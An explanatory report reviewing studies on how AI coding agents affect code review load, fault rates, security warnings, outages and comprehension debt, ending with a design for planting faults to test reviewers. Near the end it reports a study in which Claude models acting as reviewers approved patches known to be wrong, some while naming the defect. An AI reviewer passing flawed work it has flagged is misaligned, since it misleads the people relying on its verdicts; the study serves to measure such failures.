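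For background agents, the same calculation works for commits but underestimates pull requests, predicting a rise of about 20% when the measured rise was 72%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' ability to create pull requests themselves. With autocomplete, a person still has to assemble the code into a commit and decide whether it is ready for others to see, which limits how much reaches reviewers. A background agent can do both without help, so final review may be the first step where human effort runs short.

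The ceiling depends on counting the agent's work that needs human review only if people have time to check it, which supporters of automated checks would dispute. In the opening example, reviewers with 36 hours can check 54 of the 90 pull requests at 40 minutes each, so the model excludes the other 36. But at the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests received no human review, and at least some of those changes presumably worked. The model allows for full automation, in which AI output needs no human check, but it can't show whether automated review is good enough to justify that.

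Chen and Stratton forecast output up to 2031 with a different model, which also allows AI to change the quality of the code. According to Woodruff, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Faster review would therefore leave companies with about 2.8 times as much software in 2031 as they would have otherwise (4.414 ÷ 1.578).

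These are simulations of two scenarios, and much can change in five years. The November estimates already differed a lot from the August ones. Woodruff is more worried about how managers will use the larger number. A company can speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by letting more changes through automatically. Either would shorten overall waiting times, as the second did at He and colleagues' company.

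### What changes when nobody watched the agent

Neither company study shows how reviewers handle background agents' work. Cursor and Claude Code, the two tools in He and colleagues' usage logs, can both work with or without supervision, and in-house agents arrived only near the end of the study period. Chen and Stratton's usage data cover Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, and their category of agents includes any tool that can carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously. Demirer and colleagues isolate the pull requests that background agents create but do not separately measure what reviewers do with them.

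Pull requests from background agents are likely to take longer to review, because the reviewer may be the first person to see the code. A company that switches from interactive to background agents could therefore give its reviewers more work even if it opens no more pull requests than before.

Some direct evidence from public projects points towards faster review. Li and colleagues found in 2025 that reviews of pull requests from Codex, then a new background agent, took about a tenth as long as reviews of human-written ones. Rejected pull requests from most of the other agents also closed faster than rejected human ones. Li and colleagues questioned how thorough the Codex reviews were. Many of the people who merged these changes may also have requested them and so already known what to look for, unlike a colleague reviewing the change at a company.

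Agents also may not be the cause of thinner reviews. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 public repositories before and after agents started contributing. The data come from the AIDev collection of agents' pull requests, so the agents probably did most of their work in the background. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development.

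This weakens the case for blaming agents when reviewers leave fewer comments or approve more changes over time, as Yu and colleagues found among reviewers of agents' pull requests. AI could still be a cause, because developers in the comparison group may have used it in their editors without leaving a trace in the repository. If so, both groups were reviewing AI-assisted code, and the comparison would hide part of AI's effect. Developers' pull request descriptions did become 76.8% longer, a change that appeared mainly where agents were active. Longer descriptions give reviewers more context but also more to read.

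## Whether more faults get through

Reverts and bug reports stayed roughly flat in both company studies, even at the company where a third of pull requests skipped human review. But both counts leave out faults that nobody has noticed, so they can stay flat while more faults reach users.

### The same revert rate with six times the faults

Suppose 5% of the team's changes contain a serious fault both before and after it goes from 30 pull requests a week to 90. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of these faults when they have plenty of time and 60% when they are hurried, and that someone soon notices half of the faults that get through before the increase, but only a quarter once the team is releasing more code than anyone can keep track of.

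| Each week | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 30 | 90 |
| Serious faults in them | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Faults that get through | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Faults that someone notices and reverts | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Reverts per 100 pull requests | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The team now lets through twice as many faults per pull request and six times as many in total, yet its revert rate is the same. Its acceptance rate even looks better, rising from 96% to 97% if reviewers reject only the changes in which they find a serious fault.

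The numbers are invented, and a real team might get better at noticing faults as it grew. But a steady rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults there were to find, and researchers can rarely establish that for real projects.

### What acceptance rates measure

Early studies of agents' pull requests mostly reported how often projects accepted them. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests written with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 that the same people had submitted to the same projects without it. Projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those accepted, 54.9% and 58.5% respectively needed no revision. Claude Code ran in the user's terminal at the time, so this was probably mostly interactive work, and the models are long out of date.

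Projects often rejected the Claude Code changes for reasons that had little to do with faults, such as preferring another solution. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the discussion, test results and commits of 717 agent pull requests in popular public projects. Nine in ten came from Codex, Devin and Copilot, so most were probably background work.

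Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 35.7% had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% were closed with no visible explanation. Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejection rates greatly overstate agents' errors. The rates do overstate errors, but 35.7% is a minimum, because some of the unexplained rejections may also have been agent failures. Agent failures made up 53% of rejections with a known reason, and they would make up 69% of all rejections if every unexplained one was a failure.

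Merged pull requests can also make agents look better than they are. Reviewers visibly helped with 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests, half the time by giving feedback and half by adding commits. They often supplied missing tests or enforced the project's conventions. They helped with 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. Codex may have written better code, or the people who merged its work may have checked it before opening the pull request or barely checked it at all.

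Statistical models can predict quite well whether a pull request will be accepted without analysing what its code does. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used only details available when someone opens a pull request, such as its size, the length of its description and the project's popularity. The best models scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy, though a high score is easier to reach when most pull requests merge. A project's habits and the way a change is presented seem to account for much of what gets accepted.

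### Repairs after the merge

A fault that gets past review may lead to a later repair. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) looked for repairs to pull requests that popular public projects had merged in the first half of 2025. Most of the agents' pull requests came from Codex, Devin and Copilot. They counted a later pull request as a fix only if it corrected something the earlier one had introduced. They used a language model to identify these fixes and checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

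Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merges received such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The difference per change is small, but it adds to the effect of merging more changes. At these rates, a team would make about 0.7 fixes a week for 30 human merges and 3.3 for 90 agent merges.

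Some of the gap may reflect when people check the code. Projects often merge agents' pull requests within minutes or hours, so a mistake that a human author might have corrected before the merge may need a separate fix afterwards. Users could run into the fault before that fix arrives.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found a similar pattern in newer data from May 2025 to May 2026. They tracked lines added to 182 public projects and identified agents' work from names and signatures in the commits, so their figures mix interactive and background use. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human lines, but corrective commits affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

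Xia and Miller also found that agents' code was rewritten more, relative to human code, in projects that merged more work without review. An extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more such rewriting. This is some of the most direct evidence that skipping review does harm, but the confidence interval barely excludes no effect, and the measure counts all rewriting, including harmless improvements.

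Merging without review may also have become less common in public projects. Agarwal and colleagues found that over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the steady level for human-written ones, about 14%. At the company where He and colleagues work, however, the unreviewed share of all pull requests nearly tripled. Even in the public projects, 40.1% of agents' pull requests had no reviewer other than the person who started the agent.

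### How researchers' choices change the answer

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found less cause for concern. In its data from December 2024 to July 2025, teams reverted 6.1% of merged Codex pull requests within 90 days, compared with 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. The rates for the other three agents were close to the human rate. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

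The good result for Codex is weaker than it looks. Kraishan searched for commits that mentioned a revert in their message and touched the file the pull request had changed most. Some of those commits may have undone someone else's work on that file. Only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from projects that also supplied human pull requests for comparison. Thousands of the Codex changes therefore came from other projects, some of which may rarely revert anything.

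Choices like these can decide the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) used 88 combinations of methods to analyse how long 854,139 lines of code lasted before anyone modified them. They class Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-supervised and Devin as fully autonomous, although people often leave Copilot and Codex to work alone too.

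Code from the agents the researchers call supervised lasted at least as long as human code under almost every method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code being modified sooner than human code. Only three did when they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together.

In the same team's earlier study, 30.1% of human-written lines had changed by the end of 2025 when the researchers left out generated files and code copied from other projects. Including those files raised the figure to 50.3%, because updating copied code can replace thousands of lines at once. The agents' figure was about 23% either way, so including the files made agents' code look much more durable by comparison.

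Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also repeated five published designs on their data and could change the result of each with a single choice. Xia and Miller's finding about corrections depended on how they decided which commits were bug fixes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' hand-checked sample, 90% of the fixes the language model had accepted were genuine, but their comparison is based on only 74 agent merges that needed a fix.

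How long code lasts is also an ambiguous sign of quality. A team may leave a line alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because everyone is afraid to change it. Together, these studies make a modest increase in repairs plausible, but they don't establish its size. Most of the data come from 2025, when the agents were much less capable.

### Security flaws and code structure

Security scanners can find a weakness before anyone runs into it, so they avoid some of the problems with counting repairs. Xia and Miller ran one on each commit and found 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agents' code as in human code, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. Serious known vulnerabilities in outside packages were also 1.15 times as common.

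Kraishan got the opposite result from the older data. At least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was about eight times as large as the others, which gave it more room for mistakes. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

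The two studies used different tools in different periods, and a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. Xia and Miller's result is probably more relevant to current agents because their data run to May 2026. Neither study shows how much agents improve when they scan their own work, as GitHub's agent now does by default.

The evidence on maintainability is also mixed. In Kraishan's data, Codex left fewer notes about unfinished work and fewer overlong lines than people did, while Claude Code wrote more deeply nested code, which is harder to follow. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code rose by ten percentage points, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction rose by about 8%. The rise was about the same for people's commits alone, so people were doing some of the extra repair work.

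### Outages and tighter approval

Outages are harder to overlook than most bugs. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI code has caused outages at four in five organisations. But almost any organisation that merges enough changes will eventually have an outage. If each change had a one in 500 chance of causing one, the chance of at least one outage in 1,000 changes would be 86% (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). The four-in-five figure doesn't show whether the same amount of human-written code would have caused outages at fewer organisations.

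Amazon has tightened its approval rules after outages, but it disputes that AI was to blame. In December 2025, a fault in one region interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times linked the incident to AI, but Amazon said a user had made a mistake with access controls that could have happened with any tool. Amazon still began requiring peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use.

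In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week, one lasting six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises press reports based on internal documents. An early draft of a briefing listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes to the site's most critical parts. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that a 90-day programme would require two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems.

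The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The reports of two reviews and Amazon's denial may both be accurate, since a rule covering every change to a critical system isn't specifically about AI.

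None of these accounts describes a background agent's pull request getting past a reviewer. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people were relying on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", but didn't connect this to a particular outage. Another engineer told Chen and Stratton about outages from AI-generated commits and a new rule requiring senior approval. This is closer to what critics of thin review fear, but it is one person's account of an unnamed company.

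On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide, and the next day the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports a less direct link in other outages, where organisations had hurried to repair security flaws that AI had found. AI can therefore increase the risk of an outage without writing any code, by giving people more to fix at once.

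### Code that nobody on the team knows well

A fault in Microsoft's software caused no trouble for over three months because it appeared only under a certain kind of load (Woodruff, 2026, *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*). When an old fault surfaces, someone has to work out what the code was supposed to do. If an agent wrote the code and the reviewer approved it without reading it closely, nobody on the team may ever have known what it was supposed to do.

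Some programmers call the gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand "comprehension debt". Agarwal and colleagues include comprehension debt in their theory of code review. This shows that people are worried about the gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

The available measurements are small or indirect. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students understood their program less well after an interactive agent had edited it. In Newman and colleagues' survey, reviewers said authors were more often unable to explain their changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding by Seo and colleagues that developers feel less ownership of code as agents become more autonomous. None of these studies followed a team for years to see whether it had more trouble with later repairs.

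Older research on human-written code suggests why more faults might get through review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites studies that found more defects after release in parts of a program that had low review coverage, or more reviewers who lacked experience of that part.

Farrag's own study shows one way reviewers use such experience. Of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% named existing code outside the change, and the true share is probably higher because the automatic method missed many references. In one project, a reviewer pointed out that an existing function was the more common way to do what the agent was documenting. Someone who knew only the diff could not have made that comment. Reviewers also made such comments on human-written changes, so the need for this knowledge isn't unique to agents' work.

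The counterargument is that agents can also explain and repair code. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' merges came from the same agent that had written the original, and 27.4% came from people. Earlier studies cited in the same paper found that human developers fixed only about half of the bugs they had introduced, so teams have long had to repair code whose author was unavailable.

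These figures show only who submitted the repair, and "the same agent" means the same product. A person may have found the fault, worked out its cause and told the agent what to change.

An agent also can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as the delivery company's rule about spaces. A team that relies on agents for explanations may do well for years, until it meets a fault that the agent can't explain and that no colleague remembers enough to help with.

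### Planting faults to test reviewers

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some. Someone who isn't reviewing adds known, harmless faults to randomly chosen pull requests, and a separate check stops those faults from reaching users. In the postcode fix, for example, the planted fault could be a pattern that accepts an empty postcode. The share of planted faults found is a direct measure of the reviewers' scrutiny, and the team can get it without waiting for something to break.

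The team could compare reviews of background agents' work with reviews of human work, or compare quiet weeks with busy ones. If reviewers find a share *p*₁ of the faults in one group and *p*₂ in the other, and *p̄* is the average of the two, the number of faults needed in each group is about

[1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the specified difference if it exists. Telling 60% from 40% takes about 97 faults per group, or 194 in all. Telling 60% from 50% takes nearly 390 per group. The formula treats each result as independent, so a test in which the same few people review most of the faults would need more faults.

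A team that handles 90 pull requests a week and plants a fault in one of every 50 would need about two years to plant 194. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could plant a fault in one of every 100 and finish in under three months. Most teams would have to pool their results with other teams to make the test practical.

Researchers have tried parts of this design. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts, though not in code under review. Singh and colleagues included incorrect revisions in their experiment on AI labels, but reviewing those short revisions is quite different from reviewing a real pull request at the end of a long queue.

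*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested three Claude models as reviewers on patches that looked plausible but were known to be wrong. In 163 reviews, the model named a specific concern about how the code worked but passed the patch anyway, and in 106 it raised no concern. One model, Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at a high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews described the actual defect. The model may have detected the problem but treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require.

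A test of human reviewers should therefore record their comments as well as their decisions. A reviewer who misses a fault may need more time or better knowledge of the code, while one who mentions the fault but still approves the change may need a clearer rule about what should block a merge.

Planted faults also have to resemble the ones agents introduce. If a team plants only obvious mistakes, its reviewers could score well and still miss every wrong assumption. Faults from the team's past incidents would be more realistic, but the test only works if reviewers don't recognise them. It would be fair to tell reviewers that tests take place without saying when, although they might then read more carefully than usual.
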